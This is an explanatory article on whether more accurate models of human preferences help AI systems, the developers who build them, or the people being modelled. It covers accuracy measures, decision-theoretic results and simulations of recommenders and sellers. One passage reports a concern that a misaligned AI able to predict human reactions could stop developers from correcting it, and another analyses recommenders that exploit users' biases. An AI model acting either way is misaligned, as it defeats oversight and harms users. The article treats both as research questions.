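# Does an AI benefit from a more accurate model of human preferences?

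## What a model of human preferences is and how its accuracy is measured

Many AI systems contain a part that predicts what people want. A video service estimates which clip a viewer will play next. Companies that build chatbots train a second network on human comparisons between answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. A household robot would have to work out from its owner's habits where the cups go. In each case, engineers can improve the predictions with more data or a better theory of how people choose. Researchers in several fields of AI study whether that improvement is good, and for whom.

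A more accurate model of human preferences makes an AI more likely to give people what they want, and less likely to waste effort or do harm by guessing wrong, if two assumptions hold. The model must predict what people want, as opposed to what they do or approve of, and the AI's purpose must be to provide it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argue in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters a great deal whether each improvement in the model also makes the AI's estimate of people's goals more accurate.

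### Wants, approval and choices

A human model is any part of an AI that predicts what people want, choose, believe or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant, AI safety researchers writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the term for models of stated preferences, behaviour and approval, and also for systems that imitate human thinking without aiming to capture preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish actual preferences from approval, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, and people may be unable to state them. Approval is a person's judgement of an outcome or an answer with the time and information they have, so it depends on what looks good to them. It is a proxy for actual preferences that usually but not always agrees with them. Kumar and Garrabrant classify every model of humans as a proxy too.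 Even a highly accurate predictor of whether people will say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes predicts only those answers, not what people would want on reflection.

Choices are another proxy, and the easiest to record. Suppose a woman wants to be asleep by eleven but is watching a series she would give five stars. At five to eleven an episode ends, the next one starts, and she watches it, as she did the night before. A perfect model of her choices would predict that she watches another episode, and a perfect model of her approval would predict the five-star rating. A perfect model of her actual preferences would predict that, on reflection, she would rather the next episode had not started. All three models are correct, but a service that acted on the third would treat her quite differently from one that acted on either of the others.

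Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe the viewer on this sort of evening as having two selves. An impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A forward-looking self decides only when the impulsive one does not react. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the actual ones, and acknowledge that this is a perspective they adopt. One could instead say that the viewer has two inconsistent sets of preferences, in which case "accurate about her preferences" has no single meaning. Defining actual preferences by reflection also favors the forward-looking self.

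### Reward function and planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supply a notation for the gap between wanting and doing. A reward function, R, is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is (in their paper, a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation). A planner, p, is the way a person turns preferences into choices, with their biases and mistakes. Mathematically the planner is a function: it takes a reward function as its input and returns a human policy, π, which is what the person does in each situation. So

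$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The viewer's reward function R might assign 0.8 to going to bed early and 0.3 to watching another episode. Her planner, which turns R into a policy, is biased toward whatever is already on the screen, so she keeps watching. With the same R, a planner without that bias would have her go to bed early.

An AI can observe only π. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI that already predicted π perfectly would learn nothing more by watching her, and it still couldn't determine R, because she would behave the same way if she loved the series more than sleep and planned perfectly. To infer R from π, a system needs assumptions about p. A common one is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. The viewer's mistakes all go in the same direction, so a system using that assumption would conclude that she likes staying up late.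 A model like this one, with wrong assumptions about how people choose, is called misspecified.

### Three measures of accuracy

Since nobody can check a model against R directly, researchers check it against choices or judgements that they can record.

Ranking accuracy is the share of compared outputs that a model puts in the same order as people do. If people prefer one answer in each of 100 pairs, and the model scores that answer higher in 84 of them, its ranking accuracy is 84%. This is the usual measure for reward models, the networks that developers train to predict which of several outputs people prefer and then use to score another model during training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder version for most of its test. The reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. The best average was 84.1,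 with category scores ranging from 66.3 on precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u") to 98.4 on spotting answers that stray from the question.

Average log loss uses the model's probabilities and not just its ordering. For each choice, one takes the probability that the model assigned to what the person in fact did, and then the negative of its natural logarithm:

$$\text{average log loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat{\pi}(\text{choice}_t).$$

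A choice to which the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum, and one to which it gave 10% adds 2.30, so lower is better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used this measure to test Centaur, a language model they had further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. On people whose data they had held back from training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama, the language model they had started from, and 0.56 for specialised models from cognitive science. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64% on the choice the person made, and 0.58 to about 56%.

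KL divergence (after the mathematicians Kullback and Leibler) compares the model's predicted probabilities with the person's real ones, over every action open to them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat{\pi}(a)}.$$

A perfect match gives a divergence of zero. If the viewer watches on 80% of nights, a model that puts the figure at 60% has a divergence of 0.09, and a model that puts it at 50% has a divergence of 0.19. Hong and colleagues measure a human model's error both as the worst-case divergence over all situations and candidate reward functions and as the average divergence over the situations the person actually encounters. When the divergence is taken in this direction, a model that rules out something the person sometimes does has an infinite error.

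Over many choices, average log loss equals KL divergence plus a term for the person's own unpredictability. For someone who watches on 80% of nights, that term is 0.50, so even a perfect model of her would have an average loss of 0.50. A figure like Centaur's 0.44 therefore means little unless it is compared with another model's figure on the same data.

### Measures that disagree

Suppose now that the viewer watches on 60% of nights. Model A puts the probability at 99%, and model B puts it at 45%.

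| | Predicted probability of watching on | Likelier choice ranked first? | Average log loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | yes | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| Model B | 45% | no | 0.72 | 0.05 |

Model A does better than Model B on ranking but much worse on the other two measures. A is the better choice for someone who only needs to predict the more likely outcome, but B is better when the decision depends on how often she will stop.

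Reward models are exposed to the same split, because developers train them on one measure and grade them on another. In the standard recipe, which Malik and colleagues follow, the model gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer to the second:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

A 1-point lead in score means a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a 3-point lead means 95%. Training minimises log loss on these probabilities, but ranking accuracy counts a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 3 as equally correct. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, criticise evaluation by accuracy alone partly for this reason. They add that accuracy depends on which outputs are compared, so a good benchmark score may mislead when the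 model later judges different kinds of answers.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2. A model is well calibrated if, roughly, the answers it gives a 70% chance of being the best are the best about 70% of the time. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small mistake can ruin an answer.

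Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) report a starker case in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, which tested Centaur and Llama on a game with two options. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Given a simulated learner's past moves, Centaur predicted the next move better than Llama did. The researchers then had each model play alone, with its own choices fed back to it. After the odds swapped, Llama switched to the better option much like the learner did, but Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. A rule that simply repeats the last move shows how this can happen, since it predicts most moves correctly but misses the switch.

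The two groups disagree about another game, for which they had human data. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people (54.1 against 52.8 on average). Namazova and colleagues examined how its choices changed as the rounds ran out and did not find the human shift from exploring the options to exploiting the better one, so a model can match people's total score and still play differently from them.

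A single average can also hide where a model is weakest. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared human ratings of answers to open-ended questions with scores from several kinds of model, including reward models. The correlation was substantially lower when the raters disagreed or the answers were of similar quality. In these cases, recognising a good answer is least useful for predicting a person's rating, so knowledge of that particular person would help most.

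People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their preferences. In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If each judgement is an independent draw from fixed odds, the best possible ranking accuracy on such comparisons is between 68% and 80%, though this range is rough because the sample is small. The score of 84.1 on RewardBench 2 does not contradict this range, because Malik and colleagues chose to test whether reward models can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and mostly excluded matters of taste.

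### Beneficial for whom

Even if a model does well on all of these measures, "beneficial" is ambiguous, because better predictions may benefit the AI, its developer or the person whose preferences are modelled. The AI benefits if it gets better at achieving its goal, which here means whatever its training or design makes it pursue and doesn't imply wishes or feelings. The developer benefits if the predictions help it achieve its aims, which may be revenue, reputation or a safe product. The person benefits if the results are better by the standard of her actual preferences.

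A more accurate model of a viewer's preferences can benefit a streaming service's recommender and the company while harming the viewer. Suppose the recommender is designed to maximize minutes watched. If it predicts more accurately when her self-control is weak, it can keep her watching longer, which serves its objective but makes her lose sleep. The company also sells more advertising, though perhaps only for a while, because in a mathematical model by Kleinberg and colleagues, changes that steadily raise engagement can end with the user abruptly quitting.

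Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm's objective, in general, as a mixture of making users happier and transferring value from users to the firm. An accurate model of human preferences helps with both. They also show that a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still make them worse off if it treats what they watch as proof of what they want.

The answer therefore depends largely on what the AI is for. Some systems are meant to help the person they model, while others are meant to get something from that person, such as attention, money, approval or a change of mind. A reward model's predictions are used to train another system. Many tasks, such as theorem proving, do not concern people, and Kumar and Garrabrant think the case for leaving out human models altogether is strongest for these tasks. Whatever the AI's purpose, better knowledge of human preferences might also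 change what it ends up pursuing. If so, its present goal is a poor guide to how it will use that knowledge.

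## When more accurate information must help the system that has it

Free information never lowers an AI's expected success at its goal, whatever that goal is. The statistician I. J. Good proved this result in decision theory in a short note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The theorem covers a model of human preferences because a prediction of what someone wants is information.

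However, this result assumes that getting the information takes no resources, that the AI updates correctly from sound beliefs, that its goal stays fixed and that nobody reacts to what it knows. It also compares having some information with not having it, whereas developers usually want to compare a more accurate model with a less accurate one.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an AI can either act now or first see a prediction e, at no cost, and then act. Let Pr(e) be the probability the AI gives to seeing each possible prediction, and U(a | e) the utility it expects from action a if the prediction is e. Utility here is a number for how well an outcome serves the AI's own goal. An AI that acts now has to choose one action to cover every case, so the most it can expect is

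$$\max_a \sum_e \Pr(e)\,U(a \mid e).$$

If it waits, it can choose a different action for each prediction, and it expects

$$\sum_e \Pr(e)\,\max_a U(a \mid e).$$

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. Let a* be the best action without the prediction. Whatever the prediction turns out to be, a* is still one of the options, so

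$$\max_a U(a \mid e) \;\geq\; U(a^* \mid e).$$

If we multiply both sides by Pr(e) and sum over all predictions, the right-hand side becomes the value of acting now, which proves the theorem. The AI therefore expects to do at least as well by choosing after it sees the prediction as by choosing now. It can always still take a*, and it expects to do strictly better if it might see a prediction that makes some other action better than a*. The difference between the two formulas is the value of information.

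### Two dishes and three goals

Suppose an AI picks one of two dishes for a person who prefers dish A with probability 0.6 and dish B with probability 0.4. If the AI's goal is to help and it knows nothing else, it serves A and succeeds 60% of the time.

Now suppose the helper has a predictor that is right 80% of the time, whichever dish the person prefers. The probability that the person prefers the predicted dish rises to 0.86 after a prediction of A and to 0.73 after a prediction of B. The helper should therefore serve the predicted dish, which raises its success rate from 0.6 to 0.8.

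A predictor that is right only 60% of the time does not improve the helper's choice of dish. After a prediction of A, the helper serves A, as it would have done anyway. After a prediction of B, the person is equally likely to prefer either dish, so switching to B gains nothing. The predictor does make the helper's model of the person more accurate, lowering average log loss from 0.67 to 0.65, but not by enough to change what the helper should serve.

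Other goals put the same 80% predictor to other uses:

| The AI's goal | Choice without the predictor | Choice with the predictor | How often the AI reaches its goal | How often the person gets the preferred dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the preferred dish | A | the predicted dish | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| Leave the person dissatisfied | B | the other dish | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Sell dish B | B | B | 1 → 1 | 0.4 → 0.4 |

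The theorem holds in every row. The predictor is exactly as valuable to the AI that works against the person as to the one that helps. It has no value to the AI that is paid to sell B, though it would be useful if that AI could also vary its price or pitch. The theorem has no term for the person's welfare, so we can't use it to determine whether a better model of someone is good for them.

### When one source is better for every goal

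Good's theorem compares having a source of information with having none. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is better than another for every possible goal.

His answer uses garbling, which means adding random noise to a source's output without looking at the truth. If someone reverses the 80% predictor's output at random one time in three, the result is right 60% of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3). The 60% predictor is therefore a garbled version of the 80% one. An AI with the better predictor could add the noise itself and then do whatever an AI with the worse predictor would do, so it can never be worse off, whatever its goal.

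By Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every goal only if the other is a garbled version of it. If neither is a garbled version of the other, each is better for some goal. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for cases with two possible states of the world, such as which of two dishes a person prefers, and left the general case open. Kosenko (2021) credits the full equivalence to that paper and a 1953 paper.

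Many pairs of sources fail the test, including pairs in which one source is clearly more accurate. For example, a new predictor might always be right about people who prefer A but right only 60% of the time about people who prefer B. Its overall accuracy is 84%, and its average log loss is 0.39, compared with 0.49 for the 80% predictor. It is also better than the 80% predictor for the simple helper in the example.

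But suppose dish A contains nuts, and people who prefer B do so because nuts make them ill. Serving the preferred dish scores 1, serving B to someone who prefers A scores 0, and serving A to someone who prefers B scores −3. With no predictor, the AI should always serve B, for an average score of 0.40. The 80% predictor raises that to 0.56. The 84% predictor is more accurate by both measures, but it misses too many of the people who would fall ill. Following it would score only 0.36, so the AI should ignore it and always serve B.

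### Where the premises fail

Most apparent exceptions to Good's theorem break one of its premises. A standard reply to them, which the philosopher Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, is that they involve a hidden loss from learning itself. In the simplest case the loss is obvious. If running the 80% predictor loses the helper more than the 0.2 it gains, the helper should do without it.

Sometimes gathering information causes harm. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. In other cases, the harm comes from having the information. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would enjoy the novel more. Reading a plot summary first would reveal the villain and make the biography the better choice, so the person does better to choose without reading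 it. An AI buying a surprise present has a similar problem, because asking the person what they want spoils the surprise.

The AI must also draw the right conclusions from the information. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and who should therefore refuse the experiment. Real systems have a more ordinary version of this problem. The averages in Good's proof use the AI's own probabilities, so the theorem shows only that the AI will *expect* to do better. Suppose the helper believes that its predictor is right 80% of the time, but the predictor learned from a different population and is right about only 30% of these diners. The helper will then succeed with 30% of them, when it could have succeeded with twice as many by always serving A.

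Correct new information can still do harm if the AI combines it with something false. A commenter on the essay *More accurate models can be worse* offers an example from databases, where software uses statistics about the data to choose the most efficient way to answer a query. More detailed statistics usually fix a bad choice, but occasionally lead the software to a worse plan.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's theorem to evidence that makes something more likely without making it certain. Predictions about people are usually evidence of this kind. Skyrms also drops nearly all assumptions about how the learning happens. The AI only has to trust its future beliefs, meaning that if it knew it would later give something a 70% chance, it would give it a 70% chance now. This is close to the calibration that researchers test in reward models.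 But Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 40% and 70%", under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide.

Good's theorem requires the goal to stay fixed between learning and acting. Skyrms gives the counterexample of a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst option. Or suppose that studying its customers turned the helper into a seller of dish B. The person would then get the preferred dish 40% of the time instead of 60%, so judged by its present goal, the helper should decline to study them. Because the theorem takes the goal as given, it can't be used to estimate how likely such a change is.

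### When other people know what the AI knows

Information can hurt even a flawless decision-maker when other people know it has the information and react to that. Suppose two parties divide $10. Each names a whole-dollar demand, and if the demands add up to more than $10, both get nothing. If they choose at the same time, $5 each is a natural outcome. Now suppose the second party sees the first party's demand before making its own, and the first party knows this. The first party demands $9, and the second party's best response is to take the remaining $1. It gets $4 less than before because the first party knew it would see the demand. If it had looked in secret, the first party would still have demanded $5, and the second party would have lost nothing.

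*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes a general pattern in which seeing the first move hurts the second player when moving first is an advantage. In a related case, Jamison and Karlan note that if two bidders in an auction value an item equally and both know it, theory predicts that each will bid exactly that value, leaving the winner no profit. Two AI bidding agents with perfect models of each other's clients could end up in the same position.

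More information can produce almost any pattern of gains and losses. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) give examples in which information helps both players, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who does not, or harms both. They find one exception, which holds only under certain conditions, in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

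The hostile AI in the dish example plays a game of that kind. Suppose the person can go home and cook, which satisfies them 30% of the time. Without the predictor they stay, because staying satisfies them 40% of the time. If they know the AI has the predictor, they go home, because staying would satisfy them only 20% of the time. They are then dissatisfied 70% of the time, which is less than the 80% the AI would achieve if they could not react, but more than the 60% it achieved without the predictor.

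Information is also safe at the opposite extreme, where a single outcome is best for all the players. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) proves that in such games better information makes possible an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) that is at least as good for everyone as any they could reach with less. It also shows that where no single outcome is best for everyone, there is a game with the same possible payoffs in which some player prefers having less information. More accurate information is therefore safe for an AI that fully shares a person's goal, as it is for one wholly opposed to it. It can hurt an AI whose goals only partly conflict with the person's, as goals do in most negotiation and trade.

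Others can also predict what the AI will know and react in advance. A commenter on *More accurate models can be worse* imagines a being that wants the password to a vault. It will threaten to maim someone only if it correctly predicts that they know the password. A person who knows the password is then worse off, even if they would never use it.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case without threats. A psychologist puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she expects a person to choose when they have no evidence about which one holds the money. If she predicts well, the person gets the dollar by choosing without evidence. If they first read a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, they would follow it and expect only 90 cents.

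For some decision theories, even a silent, harmless predictor makes the theorem fail. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box holds $1,000 either way. A chooser who treats their own choice as evidence of what the experimenter did will take only the opaque box. Skyrms explains that such a chooser would turn down a free look inside it, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and the experimenter would probably have predicted this and left the opaque box empty.

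### Lower error and useful information

Even when all of Good's premises hold, his theorem covers only adding information. Developers typically replace an old model with a new one that has lower error, and the new model may lack information that the old one had.

*More accurate models can be worse* gives the example of a hungry tourist. A villain steals the tourist's map and replaces it with a long book that lists who lives in every home in the city. The book contains far more information about the city than the map did, and a predictive model built from it could plausibly achieve a lower error on facts about the city, but the book doesn't list any restaurants.

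The essay's other example is meant to show that a more accurate model can be less useful even on average over many goals, and not only for someone with a need as unusual as the tourist's. The villain locks the tourist in a room where a wrong password sets off a deadly machine, and offers to swap the book for a whole library about the room. The library covers the saws and the poison gas in detail, but the password was on page 152 of the book. Almost any goal requires getting out alive, so the library is still less useful than the book when averaged over goals.

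A commenter objects that accuracy has no meaning until someone decides which questions count, and that the natural choice is the questions the decision-making part of the system will use the model to answer. By that standard, the book was never an accurate model for a tourist. The essay's writer answers that engineers instead score a model on a sample of recorded data and train it to improve that score. The commenter seems right about which kind of accuracy would be useful, but the writer also seems right about which kind developers usually measure. The commenter also concedes that nobody knows in advance exactly which questions the model will be used to answer.

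Both examples are consistent with Good's result. A tourist who kept the map and received the book could not expect to do worse than with the map alone, ignoring the effort of carrying the book. In Blackwell's terms, neither the map nor the book is a garbled version of the other, so which one is better depends on the goal.

Researchers have measured the same problem in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and then uses the predictions to plan. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues use the term objective mismatch for the gap between the accurate predictions engineers train the model to make and the good decisions they want from it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that this mismatch can arise when a model with limited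 capacity learns from images. The model may concentrate on the background, because predicting the background reduces the error more than predicting the small moving objects that matter for control.

Lambert and colleagues compared 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" run. Models that gave a higher probability to what happened next in recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the full range of situations. They then took one pole-balancing model and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The changes they found cut the reward from 176 to 98 and slightly improved the model's predictive score.

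That experiment proves that accurate but harmful models exist, though ordinary training might rarely produce one. There is still some reason to worry, because an agent may seek out the few situations in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021, *Mismatched No More*). If the model mistakenly predicts a large reward somewhere, an agent that maximises reward will go there.

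The mismatch persists in current systems. *Video2World* (2026) tested AI coding agents on rebuilding scenes from videos as working simulations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reproduced the shapes and sizes of objects most accurately, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed more tasks. Still, smaller geometric errors generally went with more completed tasks. Developers often can't detect the mismatch because they grade only the predictions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) reviewed 34 benchmarks for predictive models and found none that tests a prediction by acting on it.

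Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained a small language model to predict what it would observe next in a text game of household chores, then measured how often it completed the chores. One version learned from the correct observations and another from observations taken from other moments in the game. Training on the mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy from 57% to 27%, but the success rate only from 37.3% to 34.6%. The untrained model succeeded 11.5% of the time.

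Most of the gain therefore came from something other than better prediction. Trained agents got stuck in loops less often and weighed more alternatives, and even a version rewarded at random reached 30.4%. When the researchers removed the list of permitted actions from the prompt, the better predictor did worse, with 9.0% success against 14.5%. These results come from one small model and concern household objects, so they are only indirect evidence about models of people. They do suggest that when a system improves after training on prediction, its developers should check whether better predictions caused the improvement.

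A perfect model would avoid the mismatch, but a system with limited capacity can't have one. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose to judge a model only by the uses the agent will make of it. Such an agent plans by repeatedly updating its estimate of how good each situation is:

$$\text{new } v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big].$$

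Here v(s) is the current estimate for situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the model predicts next, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The average is over the actions the agent might take and the situations that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of behaviours and estimates if they produce the same updates for every behaviour and estimate in the set. If an AI only has to choose a dish for a diner, a model that correctly predicts which dish will please her is value equivalent to a perfect one, even if it is wrong about what she will talk about over dinner.

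Grimm and colleagues prove that training for predictive accuracy can miss a model that would serve its purpose as well as a perfect one, even when such a model could be learned, because it spreads the model's capacity over everything it could predict. In their experiments on small tasks, such as navigating four rooms, agents did better with models trained for their intended use than with models trained to predict, especially when the models had little capacity. This advantage depends on knowing the uses beforehand. As the set of behaviours and estimates a model must support grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the perfect one, until only the perfect one is left. A robot that only chooses dinner can ignore most of what its owner wants, but one that also manages her calendar, money and medicine can safely ignore much less.

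## The same knowledge used for different goals: two worked models

In the dish example, the AI's goal was either the same as the person's, opposed to it or unrelated to it. Most commercial systems fall somewhere in between, because a company usually has to offer people something they want to get something from them. Two models of this situation, one of a video recommender and one of a seller who sets prices, are detailed enough to give numbers.

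### A recommender built to get videos watched

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a service that recommends one video a day, chosen from 1,000 new ones. A recommendation succeeds if the user watches the whole video. Each video has ten features, with values between 0 and 1. Five are things people can have preferences about, such as genre, storyline and characters. The other five are tricks, such as cliff-hangers and listicles, that keep people watching without giving them anything they value. Each user has ten matching numbers, five for her preferences and five for her susceptibility to the tricks.

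Let Δ_R² be the squared distance between the video and the user on the preference features (the sum of the five squared differences), and Δ_p² the squared distance on the tricks. The chance that she watches to the end is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}.$$

Only the preference features affect how much good the video does her. Her reward for watching it is

$$10-100\,\Delta_R^2,$$

where zero is the value of whatever she would have done instead. She therefore gains from a video only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

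Suppose the service can offer her one of two videos. Video A suits her taste but uses tricks that don't work on her. Video B suits her taste fairly well and uses tricks that work on her fairly well.

| | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance she finishes it | Reward if she does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.04 | 0.75 | 45% | +6 | +2.7 |
| Video B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |

Given the same information about her, a recommender built to get videos watched will offer B, and one built to serve her preferences will offer A.

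Gorman and Armstrong ran five recommenders on 150 simulated users and found averages close to the ones in this example. Four of the recommenders maximise completed views and differ only in the information they start with. Those with incomplete information estimate the rest by generating 1,000 possible users at random and giving more weight to the ones who fit the real user's viewing record. The fifth, which Gorman and Armstrong call aligned, always picks the video that best fits the user's preferences.

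| Goal | Known at the start | Videos watched to the end | User's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed views | nothing | under 40% at first, then rising | between the next two rows |
| Completed views | preferences | between the rows above and below this pair | least negative at first, then falling towards −2.4 |
| Completed views | susceptibility to tricks | same as for preferences | most negative at first, then rising towards −2.4 |
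| Completed views | both | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| User's preferences | both | about 46% | about +3 |

Knowing the user's preferences and knowing her susceptibilities are equally useful for getting videos watched, because the formula for watching treats them identically. But a more accurate model can help or harm her, depending on which the recommender learns first. If it starts with her preferences, it offers videos she likes, then serves her worse as it learns which tricks work on her. If it starts with her susceptibilities, it exploits them as fully as it can, then serves her better as it learns what she likes.

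The model's formulas also show roughly how users fare with the recommender that starts with no knowledge. Its safest choice for a stranger is a video with middling values on every feature. If users' numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a video leaves the average user at about −13. Full knowledge of the user raises that to −2.4. She would still be better off without the recommender, but if she uses it, she is better off when it has full knowledge of her.

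### Are biases more dangerous to know than preferences?

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, whatever its power and whatever else it knows. For an AI with limited power and a goal that isn't aligned with people's, they rank knowledge of preferences as safest, followed by knowledge of behaviour and then knowledge of biases. They reason that an AI that knows only what people want has to offer them a decent trade to achieve its goal, whereas one that knows only their biases can only exploit them.

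Gorman and Armstrong's second worry concerns AIs that developers are still trying to align. Developers will probably have to test assumptions about how behaviour relates to values, see what the AI does, and revise those assumptions. Until they finish, the AI has the wrong goal. If it can already predict how people will react, it may be able to stop them from correcting it. Gorman and Armstrong therefore want an AI to learn preferences before it gains that kind of power.

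The argument about trade is plausible, but the simulation adds little support for it. Preferences and susceptibilities play the same part in the formula for watching and differ only in the reward formula, which leaves out the tricks. The result follows from Gorman and Armstrong's assumption that exploiting a bias does the user no good. They also assumed that it does her no direct harm, which they acknowledge may be too generous, since people can suffer from knowing or suspecting that a system is exploiting them.

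The harm to users also depends on numbers that could easily have been different. If the user's alternatives were worth slightly less to her, so that she broke even at a Δ_R² of 0.15 instead of 0.1, the fully informed engagement recommender would leave her at about +1.5. By a rough calculation, three or four times as many videos would also bring the average user to break-even, because the recommender could find one that matched her better on both taste and tricks. With an unlimited supply, it would offer a video that matched her perfectly, and she would get the full reward of 10. Taste and tricks compete in this model only because the supply of videos is limited. In real life they often conflict directly, and a larger supply would not help. For example, a user may want to be asleep by eleven when the recommender's goal is to keep her up.

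The claim that biases are more dangerous to know, whatever the AI's power and knowledge, seems too strong for an AI that is trying to help. The aligned recommender ignores the user's susceptibilities, and she fails to finish its recommendations 54% of the time. If it took her susceptibilities into account, it could look for videos that are good for her and that she is likely to finish. By Good's theorem, it could not expect to do worse by her standards, and it would often do better. Some people would object to a service that used cliff-hangers on them, even for their own good, but they would be objecting to how it used the knowledge. A helper could also use that knowledge to avoid triggering the user's biases.

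Even if developers accepted the ranking, they would find it hard to act on. The simulated recommenders receive preferences and biases as separate, labelled lists. A real recommender mostly has data on what people watch, which isn't enough to separate the two. Giving it preferences without biases would require another source of information, such as people's considered judgements about what was worth their time. Even then, the separation might not last. In the simulation, the recommender given only preferences inferred the user's susceptibilities from her viewing and began to behave more like the fully informed one.

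A recommender may also have more information than it uses. The simulated recommenders have data on how long the user watched each video, but they use only whether she finished it. A person with the same data might guess that she stopped at the point she liked least. Gorman and Armstrong tested a version that learns one of her ten numbers, chosen at random, each time she rejects a video. It started as badly as the recommender with no knowledge, but soon overtook the two with partial knowledge and approached the performance of the fully informed one. Developers could therefore badly underestimate how much a system could learn about its users if they judged by its current performance.

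### A seller that learns what buyers will pay

Economists have studied how better predictions affect customers for about a century. They call the subject price discrimination, which means charging different people different prices for the same thing. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows every way a monopolist's information about its customers can divide the gains between the monopolist and those customers.

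In the paper's leading example, equal numbers of buyers value a good at 1, 2 and 3, and it costs nothing to produce. Each person buys one copy if the price is no higher than the value they place on it. Suppose there are six buyers, two at each value. If the seller can't tell them apart, it must charge everyone the same price. A price of 1 sells six copies and earns 6, a price of 2 sells four and earns 8, and a price of 3 sells two and earns 6. The seller therefore charges 2 and earns 4/3 per buyer. The two people who value the good at 3 each gain 1, an average of 1/3 across all six buyers. The two who value it at 1 go without, even though their copies would have cost nothing to make, which wastes 1/3 per buyer.

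A seller that could predict each person's value perfectly would charge exactly that. Everyone would buy, the seller would earn 2 per buyer, and the buyers would gain nothing.

Now suppose the seller has a rougher predictor that sorts the buyers into two groups. One group contains both people who value the good at 1, one who values it at 2 and one who values it at 3. The other contains the remaining two people, who value it at 2 and 3. In the group of four, a price of 1 or 2 earns 4, and a price of 3 earns 3. In the group of two, a price of 2 earns 4 and a price of 3 earns 3. If the seller charges the first group 1 and the second group 2, it earns 8 in total, as it did with no information. The buyers gain a total of 3 in the first group and 1 in the second, an average of 2/3 per person, which is twice what they gained when the seller knew nothing about them.

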